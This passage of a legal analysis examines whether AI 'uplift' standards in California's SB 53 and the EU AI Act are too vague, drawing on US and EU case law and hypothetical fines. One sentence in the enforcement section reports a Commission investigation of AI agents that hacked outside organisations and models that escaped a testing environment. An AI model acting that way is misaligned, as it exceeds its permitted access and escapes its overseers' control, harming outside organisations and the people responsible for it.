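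The Court unanimously rejected the vagueness claim, although three justices dissented on free speech grounds. Chief Justice John Roberts considered only what the activists planned to do. Congress had defined expert advice or assistance as help "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge", and teaching international law plainly qualified. Roberts also noted that the law required the activists to know that a group was on the list or engaged in terrorism. He contrasted its terms with words such as "annoying" and "indecent", whose meaning depends on the taste of the person applying them.

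In defending SB 53, California would certainly cite this case and argue that if "expert advice or assistance" is clear enough for a criminal law that restricts speech, "expert-level assistance" should be clear enough for a civil fine. But the resemblance is partly superficial. The terrorism law covers an hour of expert teaching as fully as a year of it, so nobody has to decide how expert the help was or how much difference it made. "Material" in that law refers to a list of things such as money, weapons and training, while "materially contribute" in California's definition is a question of degree. The activists also knew exactly whom they would be helping, whereas a developer has to imagine who the attacker might be.

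California's courts could bring the two phrases closer by reading "expert-level assistance" as help that normally requires specialised knowledge. That reading would be much clearer, because a developer could check whether its model explains techniques that only trained virologists know. It would also cover many models that explain such techniques badly, and leave "materially contribute" as the only test of whether the explanation mattered. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Hoffman Estates* that a federal court considering a facial challenge must consider such a reading if a state court or the enforcing agency has adopted it.

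### Fair notice from regulators

A clear regulatory history can create a fair-notice problem. In 2001 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, published guidelines suggesting that a brief, isolated expletive or image would usually not count as "indecent". In 2004 it announced instead that even a single expletive could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to programmes from 2002 and 2003, including two music award shows on Fox and an episode of *NYPD Blue* with about seven seconds of nudity. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Commission's findings because the broadcasters had no notice of the new policy when they aired the programmes. The Court did not decide whether "indecent" was itself too vague.

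The same thing could happen under an uplift standard. Suppose an agency announces that developers may compare a new model with older public models, and a company releases a model that adds two percentage points by that measure. A year later, the agency decides that the right comparison is with a search engine, which makes the gain nine points, and fines the company for the earlier release. The company would have a strong defence even if the "meaningful uplift" standard itself is constitutional. *Fox* therefore makes guidance more useful to developers, because they can rely on it until the agency withdraws it.

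*FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015) arose after hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel chain's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole more than 600,000 customers' payment details. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Wyndham's poor security was an "unfair" practice. Wyndham had no binding guidance to rely on, and it objected that the agency had never specified what security it required. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the case continue. It held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice only of what the statute might require, and under the statute, companies had to weigh likely harm to consumers against the benefits. According to the complaint, Wyndham had left important parts of its network without firewalls and stored payment card details in readable text. After two break-ins, the company had good reason to expect that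 this might fail the test.

*Wyndham* supports laws that tell developers to weigh risks against benefits, such as the verification standard in the July FRONTIER bill. The case is most useful against a developer that has taken hardly any precautions. A company that tested its model carefully and judged the results debatably would be in a stronger position than Wyndham was, particularly if nobody had misused its earlier models.

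*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) shows the limits of such broad wording. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, installed file-sharing software on a work computer and exposed the details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been unlawful, but threw out the FTC's order because it did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, each side would bring an expert to argue about what was reasonable, and the judge would have no basis in the order for choosing between them.

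The court based this ruling on how specific an order must be, not on whether the underlying statute was vague. The two cases are therefore compatible. A court can punish a plainly careless company under a general standard, but an agency cannot simply repeat that standard in an order and threaten penalties for violating it. An order not to release any model that gives "meaningful uplift" would probably fail under *LabMD*, while an order to keep a named model off the internet until the company installs a specified filter would not.

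### Whether releasing a model is speech

Courts could apply a strict test to an uplift law, rather than a lenient one, if they decide that it regulates speech. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon under export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program, and officials told him that he needed a licence to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that the code was speech, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. *Bernstein* is not binding, because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules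 before the court could rule again.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. But it also said that code makes computers do things, and that the government may have more room to regulate that function than opinions.

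These cases apply poorly to model weights, the parameters that a developer publishes in an open-weight release. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn how a program works. Researchers do study them with software, and a laboratory that publishes them shares its results with other scientists, but much the same could be true of a new strain of bacteria. On *Junger*'s reasoning, source code that describes how to build a model has a much better claim to protection than the weights.

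Developers have another argument that does not depend on weights. A chatbot helps a would-be attacker mostly by giving him words, so a law that restricts a model because those words are too informative targets the content of its output. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court applied a demanding free-speech test to the terrorism law because the activists' "support" would have consisted of speech. A state could answer that software has no opinions to protect. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. The state's answer is stronger for models that order chemicals or operate laboratory equipment, since those are actions.

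If a court treated releasing a model as speech, an uplift law would face a stricter vagueness test, and a developer could also argue that the law restricted too much lawful expression. A developer whose own model was clearly dangerous would still have difficulty winning. The Supreme Court held in *Humanitarian Law Project* that a person whose speech a law plainly forbids cannot win a vagueness challenge by pointing to unclear cases involving other people.

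### The first rulings on AI laws

The closest case so far is a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to AB 2013, a California law. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers at least twelve listed topics, such as who owns the data and when the developer collected it. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point", and that the company could not tell whether a summary had to be 100 words or 100 pages. It also objected that the twelve topics were only a minimum, so it might have to disclose more without knowing what.

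Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes his reasoning on vagueness at length. He found that even if "high-level summary" was unclear alone, a precise list followed it. The list did not have to be complete, because Ninth Circuit precedent allows a law to be clear without listing any factors. xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint and had not alleged that the word was ambiguous by industry standards.

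One part of the law refers to data used to "train" a model and another to data used in its "development". Bernal wanted evidence about the legislature's intent and the industry's usage before deciding whether they meant the same thing. He also declined to answer xAI's question about whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, because xAI had not alleged that it had any. xAI's motion had argued that the law was vague both on its face and as applied, but he treated it only as an as-applied challenge, which made hypothetical cases irrelevant. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He acknowledged that later evidence might lead to a different result.

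A developer challenging an uplift standard could expect similar treatment. The judge might point out that the developer's own framework uses "significantly" or "meaningful" without apparent difficulty. That would be less persuasive than the point about "dataset", because people in the industry broadly agree on what a dataset is, whereas Hong and colleagues found no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful. SB 53's definition also has no list to explain "expert-level assistance", as the twelve topics do for "high-level summary".

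xAI did win one useful point. The state had argued that the company could not sue yet. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains, Bernal found a credible threat of enforcement because xAI had published only a limited summary, plainly wanted to disclose nothing more, and the state would not promise to leave it alone. A developer in a similar position could challenge an uplift law without waiting for a fine.

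The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and that the court had published no decision by November 28. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now, and the district court has paused the rest of the case. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a vagueness ruling would probably threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 less than a broad free speech ruling would. This is plausible because a decision that "dataset" is vague would affect few other laws, while strict review of compelled disclosure could affect nearly all of them.

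xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, on April 9, 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*. The two sides agreed to a stay, and the legislature replaced the law before any court could rule on vagueness.

A case unrelated to AI sets a more worrying precedent for uplift laws. Eight days after Bernal's order, a Ninth Circuit panel left part of California's law on children's online privacy blocked because it was too vague, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (2026), *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*. The law prohibited businesses from using a child's data in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, lists "best interests" and "well-being" among the other terms the court found too vague. Cooley's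 *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) stresses that the provisions are only "likely" unconstitutional because the case is at a preliminary stage.

Several of the *Hoffman Estates* factors favoured California in that case. The law regulated businesses, the data provision had a mental element, and the penalties were civil, at up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. It still failed on its face, at least for now. Anyone challenging SB 53 would point out that it also relies on "material" and "materially", and that the decision binds federal trial judges in California.

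The state could reasonably reply that the harms in SB 53 are easier to identify. "Materially detrimental" described harm to a child's well-being, which people understand in different ways and which varies from child to child. SB 53 concerns deaths, serious injuries or property damage, which can be counted. The likelihood of that harm and the model's part in it remain matters of degree, but courts often decide whether one thing materially contributed to another, though usually after the event. The decision makes SB 53 more vulnerable than it looked at the start of 2026, but the difference in the harms is probably enough for it to survive a vagueness challenge.

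### Four uses of the same words

No American court has ruled on an uplift standard, so the last column of this table contains predictions. They are for a statute that uses an undefined term such as "meaningful uplift" or "expert-level assistance".

| Provision | Penalty | Mental element | Way to reduce uncertainty beforehand | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish or report | Civil fine | None | Disclose more than may be necessary | Survives |
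| Duty to follow one's own framework | Civil fine | None | Rewrite the framework | Survives on its face, but a company might win a close case |
| Ban on release | Blocked release and civil fines | None | Apply for approval, if the law provides for it | Uncertain, and depends on whether release is speech |
| Crime of releasing a model | Prison | Varies | Ask a lawyer | Probably fails without a clear mental element |

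A duty to publish or report is the easiest to defend against a vagueness challenge. A developer that is unsure whether a risk is "material" can report it anyway and lose little beyond some embarrassment and perhaps some trade secrets. Free speech challenges are the greater danger for such laws. Bernal thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a duty in the children's privacy law to write reports on risks to children because it probably violated the First Amendment. A law that requires companies to publish their opinions about a model's dangers is open to a similar challenge.

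A fine on a developer for breaching its own framework should also survive a facial challenge. The developer chose the words and presumably meant something by "significantly help", so a judge is unlikely to have much sympathy if the developer claims not to understand them. Arbitrary enforcement is a more serious concern, but in *Hoffman Estates* the Court found this danger too speculative to consider before any enforcement had taken place, so a developer would probably have to wait for evidence of arbitrary enforcement. The developer would have its best chance if it had recorded a reasonable interpretation before release, applied it consistently and told the state about it. A court could then reject the fine for lack of notice without striking down the statute.

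A ban on releasing models above some level of uplift is the hardest of the four to predict. If release is not speech, the ban is an economic regulation with civil penalties, and *Nash* and *Wyndham* suggest that a term such as "unreasonable risk" would be clear enough. Prior approval, as in the MONITOR Act, would improve notice further. If release is speech, prior approval looks like the licensing scheme in *Bernstein*. Courts require definite criteria and quick judicial review when officials decide who may speak, and "meaningful uplift" would have difficulty qualifying as a definite criterion. A ban that applied only to a company's own hosted service would probably be safer than one on publishing weights or research code, because publishers have a stronger claim to be communicating with other scientists.

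Better definitions would not settle whether a standard violates free speech. Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images defines the forbidden output fairly precisely, as a realistic intimate body part that the original photograph of an identifiable person did not show. xAI challenged that law too, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech claims. A trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue. On October 2, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put it on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The law's penalties are $500,000 per violation, and the suit shows that a developer facing a ban on what its model can do has good reason to put free-speech arguments first.

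Courts would probably strike down for vagueness a law that made it a crime to release a model that gives "meaningful uplift" and required no mental element. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on loitering by gang members and the people with them. The ban was a criminal law with no mental element and gave the police too little guidance, and the Court contrasted it with the ordinance in *Hoffman Estates*. Prosecutors would cite *Nash*, where a broad criminal standard survived, but traders in 1913 could draw on centuries of court decisions about restraints of trade, while developers have no decisions about uplift. Since *Johnson*, judges are also less willing to let people go to prison while the courts work out what a phrase means.

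Two narrower crimes would be much safer from a vagueness challenge. One would punish a developer that released a model after its own evaluation had put the model above a written threshold, and concealed the result. The other would punish wilful defiance of an order about a named model, as the July FRONTIER bill did. In both, the jury would decide what the developer knew and did, not how much uplift is too much.

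## What EU legal certainty requires of an uplift standard

To challenge a European Commission fine under the EU AI Act on grounds of vagueness, a developer would have to argue that the Act, or the Commission's use of it, breached the principle of legal certainty. On paper, this principle is more demanding than the American void-for-vagueness doctrine, which the developer could not invoke. In *Intertanko v Secretary of State for Transport* (2008), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, required rules clear enough for people to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". Judges do not apply that test literally, and few laws would pass if they did. In the same judgment, the court upheld a penalty that depended on an undefined term.

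### The rule for penalties

A stricter form of the principle covers penalties. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid punishing people for something that was not an offence when they did it. Judges have interpreted both as requiring the law to define offences and penalties clearly. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which rules on the Convention, is not part of the EU. But where the two texts protect the same right, the Charter must protect it at least as much as the Convention does, so the EU's judges in Luxembourg rely on the Strasbourg court's decisions.

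EU judges also apply this rule to the Commission's price-fixing fines on companies, although EU legislation describes those fines as not criminal. A company fined under the AI Act could expect the same treatment. In a vagueness challenge in the United States, a civil penalty would count in the law's favour.

A law satisfies the rule if people can foresee what will make them liable, even if they need to read court decisions as well as the text. The leading Strasbourg cases show how much else people may have to do.

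In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights rejected, by eight votes to one, a complaint that Greece's definition of "proselytism" had no limits. Greek law defined the offence as, "in particular", any attempt to intrude on someone's religious beliefs by such means as inducements, fraud or taking advantage of the person's naivety. A Greek court had convicted Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, after he and his wife visited a woman in Crete in 1986 and talked to her about religion. The European court accepted that many laws have to be somewhat vague to keep pace with changing circumstances, and it found that published Greek decisions had made this one clear enough. Kokkinakis won on freedom of religion instead, because the Greek courts had not shown that he used improper means.

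*Cantoni v. France* (1996) is closer to an AI company's position. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket that sold products such as vitamin C. French law reserved the sale of "medicinal products" for pharmacists, and lower courts disagreed about whether the term covered some of the goods he sold. After his conviction, he complained that the definition was too vague.

The Strasbourg court unanimously ruled against Cantoni. It held that foreseeability depends on the text, the field it covers, and the number and status of the people it addresses. A law can be foreseeable even if people need a lawyer to understand it, especially if they run a business and are used to proceeding with caution. France's highest court had taken a consistent line, so a lawyer would have warned Cantoni that he ran a real risk of prosecution.

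That last step matters for uplift because it makes a foreseeable risk of liability almost as good as a clear rule. Any competent lawyer could warn the developer of a leading model that the Commission might call the model's uplift "significant". If such a warning were enough, hardly any fine would be unforeseeable. Cantoni's lawyer, however, could have read the decisions of France's highest court and advised him which products to remove, while a lawyer advising on uplift has no decisions to read and could only recommend caution.

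### Four challenges in Luxembourg

In *Intertanko*, shipping associations challenged a 2005 directive that required member states to punish pollution from ships caused "with intent, recklessly or by serious negligence". The directive did not define serious negligence. Steamship Mutual, a shipping insurer, reported a concern that courts would treat negligence as serious whenever its consequences were serious. AI developers have reason to fear the same reasoning about uplift, because after an attack that killed thousands of people, few judges would want to call the help a chatbot gave the attacker insignificant.

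The Court of Justice upheld the directive for three reasons. Tests of this kind have to apply to more situations than a legislature could list in advance. Every member state's legal system already used the concept of negligence, and "serious" negligence could only mean a patent breach of a duty of care, judged by what the person knew and was able to do. Finally, each member state would have to write the offence into its own law.

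Only the first reason clearly carries over to uplift. No European legal system has a settled concept of "significant uplift" that a court could borrow. The AI Act is also a directly applicable regulation, so no national parliament will define the offence before the Commission imposes a fine. Judging by *Intertanko*, the Court of Justice would probably start by defining the term itself. In that case it gave "serious negligence" a meaning and then held that the directive had been clear enough. The US Supreme Court in *Davis*, by contrast, refused to save a vague criminal statute by choosing a convenient reading.

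*Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2008) concerned the size of a penalty. The Commission had fined a chemical company for fixing the price of methionine, an animal feed additive, and a lower court had reduced the fine to about €91 million. The company argued that the power to set fines of up to 10% of turnover according to the "gravity" and "duration" of an infringement gave the Commission too much discretion. The Court of Justice disagreed. The legislation set a ceiling and named the criteria, the Commission had published guidelines on how it calculated fines, and the courts could review the result. A careful company with a legal adviser could therefore foresee roughly how large its fine might be, and it had no right to know the exact figure in advance. The fining power in the AI Act has a similar structure, so this kind of challenge to the size of a fine would probably fail.

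AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, brought the boldest of these challenges. It organised meetings for companies that were fixing the prices of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. It also collected sales figures and helped settle disputes, but sold no heat stabilisers itself. The Commission imposed two fines of €174,000 each under the treaty's ban on anticompetitive "agreements" and "concerted practices". AC-Treuhand argued that nobody could have expected those words to cover a consultant that did not compete in the market. The Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide, agreed that the fines should be annulled.

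The Court of Justice upheld the fines in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), although it accepted that EU courts had not ruled on a case like this when the firm acted. Article 49 allows judges to clarify an offence gradually, provided the result was reasonably foreseeable, and the court held that the firm should have expected this one after taking advice. The ruling is severe, since the court's own adviser had reached the opposite view. It means that the first developer to lose a case about uplift could not avoid liability merely because no court had ruled on a similar case before.

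The case differs from a dispute about uplift, though, because AC-Treuhand knew that it was helping companies to fix prices and that price-fixing was illegal. It was unsure only whether the ban extended to helpers. A developer whose model raises a novice's success rate by a few points may be acting entirely lawfully, and the uncertainty is about the point at which its conduct becomes unlawful.

In *Rosneft* (2017), the Russian oil company challenged EU sanctions that the United Kingdom had backed with criminal penalties. The sanctions restricted, among other things, "financial assistance" for certain oil projects, and the parties disagreed about whether this covered a bank's processing of payments. Rosneft argued that a state could not punish people for breaking such rules before the Court of Justice had explained them. The court disagreed, citing *Cantoni* and reasoning that general categories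 usually leave grey areas at their edges, which do not invalidate a provision that is clear in the large majority of cases. It also decided that processing payments was not financial assistance.

"The large majority of cases" is the most useful phrase here for someone attacking an uplift standard. Nearly all AI models plainly give no serious help with weapons. But the duties fall mainly on the few frontier models, for which doubtful cases may be the norm. The judges would have to decide whether to count all models or only those at the frontier.

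Vagueness challenges sometimes succeed. Estonia convicted Jaak Liivik, the former head of its privatisation agency, of misusing his office in the sale of the state railway. The offence required "significant damage", which the Estonian courts found partly because Liivik had put state assets at risk and partly because he had harmed the public's sense of justice. In *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), the Strasbourg court held that these criteria were too vague and that the conviction violated Article 7. This is probably the best European precedent for a developer, because the court objected to treating a mere risk as "significant" harm. But Liivik faced a criminal conviction under a Soviet-era law, and judges would be less protective of a large company fined under a recent regulation.

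### What the AI Act and its Code require

The AI Act contains both numbers and qualitative standards, and the numbers mostly determine which developers are covered.

| Provision | What it establishes | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact capabilities (Article 3) | Capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models | Qualitative |
| Systemic risk (Article 3) | A risk specific to those capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, that can spread at scale | Qualitative |
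| Presumption (Article 51) | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise | Numeric |
| Designation (Articles 51 and 52) | The Commission may add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users | Mixed |
| Duties (Article 55) | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity | Qualitative |
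| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement | Numeric ceiling |

A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission may reject a claim that the model poses no systemic risk. Most developers can tell from these rules whether they are covered, even if compute is a poor measure of danger.

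It is much harder for developers to tell what they then have to do. Article 55 requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but does not specify how much risk may remain. The introductory recitals mention models that lower the barriers to making weapons, but do not quantify the reduction. The definition of systemic risk also requires the risk to be "specific to" capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. If an ordinary model can one day teach a novice to grow a dangerous virus, a developer could argue that this risk is no longer specific to the most advanced ones.

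The penalties are large enough for such arguments to be worth making. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is fixed at €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its turnover.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary, and most leading developers signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while other developers must show the Commission that they have another adequate means of compliance.

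The Code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. This risk includes both "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact such actors could achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The first part covers a model that lets a beginner make a known poison, and the second covers one that helps an expert make a deadlier poison. This definition is more informative than "meaningful uplift" alone, but the Code does not define "significantly" either.

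Signatories have to define the missing amounts themselves. For each listed risk, a developer must set measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it may release the model only if the risk is acceptable. California also makes developers write their own thresholds, but the requirement that tiers be measurable goes further. A signatory could not simply repeat "significantly" in its framework, but it might, for example, set the next tier at a doubling of novices' success rate.

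The developer would then know its own limit before running the test, but not whether the Commission would accept it, because the Code requires the tiers to be "appropriate". The uncertainty therefore shifts from how much uplift is too much to whether the developer chose its limit well, and a developer can at least explain and defend a choice it has written down.

### Enforcement since August 2026

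The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the Commission's four main powers: demanding information, evaluating models, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines. Corrective measures can include withdrawing a model from the market.

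So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that campaigners and researchers were still urging the EU to move from information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. The Commission does not appear to have published any decision that interprets "significantly" or finds a breach of Article 55.

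The first dispute about legal certainty may concern the Act's scope rather than uplift. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, yet Article 55 extends to systemic risks that stem from a model's "development". A company could reasonably claim that these provisions conflict. A court can settle that question for all models by interpreting the text once, but it might have to decide separately for each model whether uplift is "significant".

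Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the changes do not seem to help with uplift. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules cover systems used in sensitive settings, not the misuse of general-purpose models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes new articles that make the Commission the sole supervisor of certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under draft procedural rules for these cases, the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, but some investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. The Article 55 duty remains in force, since the AI Office was asking about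 it a month after the Omnibus appeared.

The Commission's main guidance on these duties, from July 2025, mostly covers who is subject to them. It explains which models count as general-purpose, how to count training compute and when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. It gives no figure for how much a model may lower the barriers to building a weapon.

### Zalando, Amazon and the 45 million users

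No court has considered a legal-certainty challenge to the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, so the closest rulings concern online shops. The Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando challenged their designations before the General Court, which hears such cases before any appeal to the Court of Justice.

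Zalando had about 83 million active users, but it sold many of the products itself, and the Act's duties concern content from third parties. Zalando used the value of third-party sales to estimate that only about 31 million users were attributable to those sellers, which would have put it below the threshold. It also argued that the Act did not clearly explain how to count users. The Commission had the power to specify a method in further legislation but had not done so.

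The General Court ruled against Zalando in September 2025. *Zalando v Commission* (2025), an analysis by the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody, summarises the court's reasoning on legal certainty. Rules must be clear and precise, but they need not remove all doubt about their interpretation. The Act made each company responsible for choosing a reliable way of counting, and this flexibility did not make it uncertain. The missing legislation made no difference, nor did the more detailed instructions in a related law on digital markets. Everyone who visited the site could have seen a third party's products, so sales figures were the wrong measure. Zalando could have excluded visitors who saw none only if it could reliably identify them.

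The Commission could use this ruling to defend the AI Act, arguing that developers are likewise responsible for choosing a reliable baseline and test, and that the absence of official instructions is not a defect. The Code's approach to risk tiers fits this reasoning well.

The comparison is limited, however, because Zalando knew the user threshold and was unsure only how to count its users. A developer assessing "significant" uplift may be unsure both how to measure it and how much is too much. In *Johnson*, Justice Scalia found that the combination of these two uncertainties made a law unconstitutionally vague. The General Court has so far accepted only the first, uncertainty about measurement.

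Companies evidently do not always prefer a numerical threshold, particularly when it subjects them to stricter rules. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon argued before the General Court that the legislature could have used qualitative criteria, judging platforms by their nature instead of relying on a single number, because it did not think that marketplaces posed systemic risks. The Commission had considered and rejected this approach when it drafted the law, partly because case-by-case assessment could create legal uncertainty. The court did not rule on that point, relying instead on the fact, which Amazon did not dispute, that qualitative criteria would have taken longer and cost more to apply.

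Amazon also claimed that marketplaces could not pose "systemic" risks because they do not form a system the way banks do. The judges looked at the law's purpose and read the term to mean risks to society that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. They would probably also interpret "systemic risk" in the AI Act by asking what the legislature wanted to prevent.

A German trade association supporting Amazon complained that the duties to assess and reduce risk "remain vague", and gave this as a reason to doubt that they worked. The General Court answered only that the association had not shown that this lack of precision stopped the duties from protecting consumers. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a company could tell how to comply, a question that a challenge to Article 55 of the AI Act would raise directly.

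Neither ruling is final. After its defeat, Zalando said that the lack of clear definitions undermined legal certainty, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025). It appealed to the Court of Justice on November 13, 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union* lists the case as still under appeal. Amazon has also appealed, as Tar reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (February 2026). If the Court of Justice demanded clearer instructions for counting users, the AI Act's duties would look much harder to defend.

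### A fine for "significant" uplift

Suppose two companies each release a model that raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task to 24%, compared with 15% using a search engine. The first company never tested for this. The second signed the Code and wrote in its framework that it would add safeguards if a model doubled the success rate. Its trial found only a 1.6-fold increase, so it released the model without those safeguards. The Commission decides that a gain of nine percentage points significantly lowers the barriers to building a weapon, and fines both companies for failing to assess and mitigate a systemic risk.

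The first company would almost certainly lose, because it had a duty to evaluate its model and failed to do so, however "significantly" is read. Like Wyndham in the United States, it would be objecting that the standard's boundary is unclear when its own conduct was not a borderline case.

The second company's case is harder. The Commission could not base the fine on the Code alone, because the Code is not legislation. It would have to show a breach of Article 55, and the company would reply that it could not have known from Article 55 that it had to count percentage points instead of ratios. The Commission would answer, citing *Cantoni* and *AC-Treuhand*, that a specialised company with good lawyers knew it was taking a risk. The judges would probably then define the standard themselves. They might hold that a model significantly lowers a barrier when it makes an attack with many victims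 appreciably more likely.

I would be surprising if they went on to declare Article 55 unlawful.

 Such a ruling would go further than any of the Luxembourg cases above, where the judges upheld every term that companies attacked.

The second company would do better to challenge the fine. The Commission may impose one only for an intentional or negligent infringement, and a company that ran a careful trial and applied a written threshold has a good defence against negligence. The Commission must also give reasons for its decision. If it did not explain why it measured the gain in points, or why a gain of nine points was too large, the judges could annul the fine without deciding whether the standard was too vague. They could also reduce the fine instead.

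### How the two doctrines differ

The EU has no ready equivalent of the American facial challenge. A company can rarely challenge legislation directly, so it normally waits for a decision addressed to it and then argues that the provision behind the decision is unlawful. If it wins, as the General Court explained in Amazon's case, the provision becomes inapplicable and the court annuls the decision. The provision formally remains law, although the Commission could hardly keep using it. The shipping associations in *Intertanko* instead went through a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice to declare an EU law invalid for everyone. That route is less likely here because the Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

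European judges also have more control over the penalty. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act, so a company that appeals could end up paying more.

Official guidance offers some protection in both systems, but the European version is weaker in one respect. In *FCC v. Fox*, American broadcasters escaped liability because the regulator had applied a new policy to programmes aired before it. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice let the Commission apply new fining guidelines to a cartel that had operated before they existed, because companies should expect the Commission to raise its fines. That ruling concerned only the size of a fine, and a company would have a stronger objection if the Commission changed its view of what was lawful. The court also held that the Commission cannot depart from its published guidelines in a particular case without good reason.

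A developer may also rely on the EU principle of legitimate expectations, which protects people who acted on an official assurance. The assurance must be precise, unconditional and consistent, and come from an authorised source. A letter from the AI Office accepting a search engine as the baseline might qualify, but the office's silence after receiving a company's framework would not. A lawyer's opinion would not qualify either, since the Court of Justice held in *Schenker* (2013) that companies could not avoid a cartel fine by showing that a law firm had told them their conduct was legal. European companies are therefore expected to take advice, but they bear the risk that it is wrong.

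European law has no equivalent of the stricter vagueness test that American courts apply to laws restricting speech. A restriction on freedom of expression must have a foreseeable basis in law, much as restrictions on other rights must, and it must also be proportionate. Amazon invoked freedom of expression and four other Charter rights, and the General Court dismissed its whole action.

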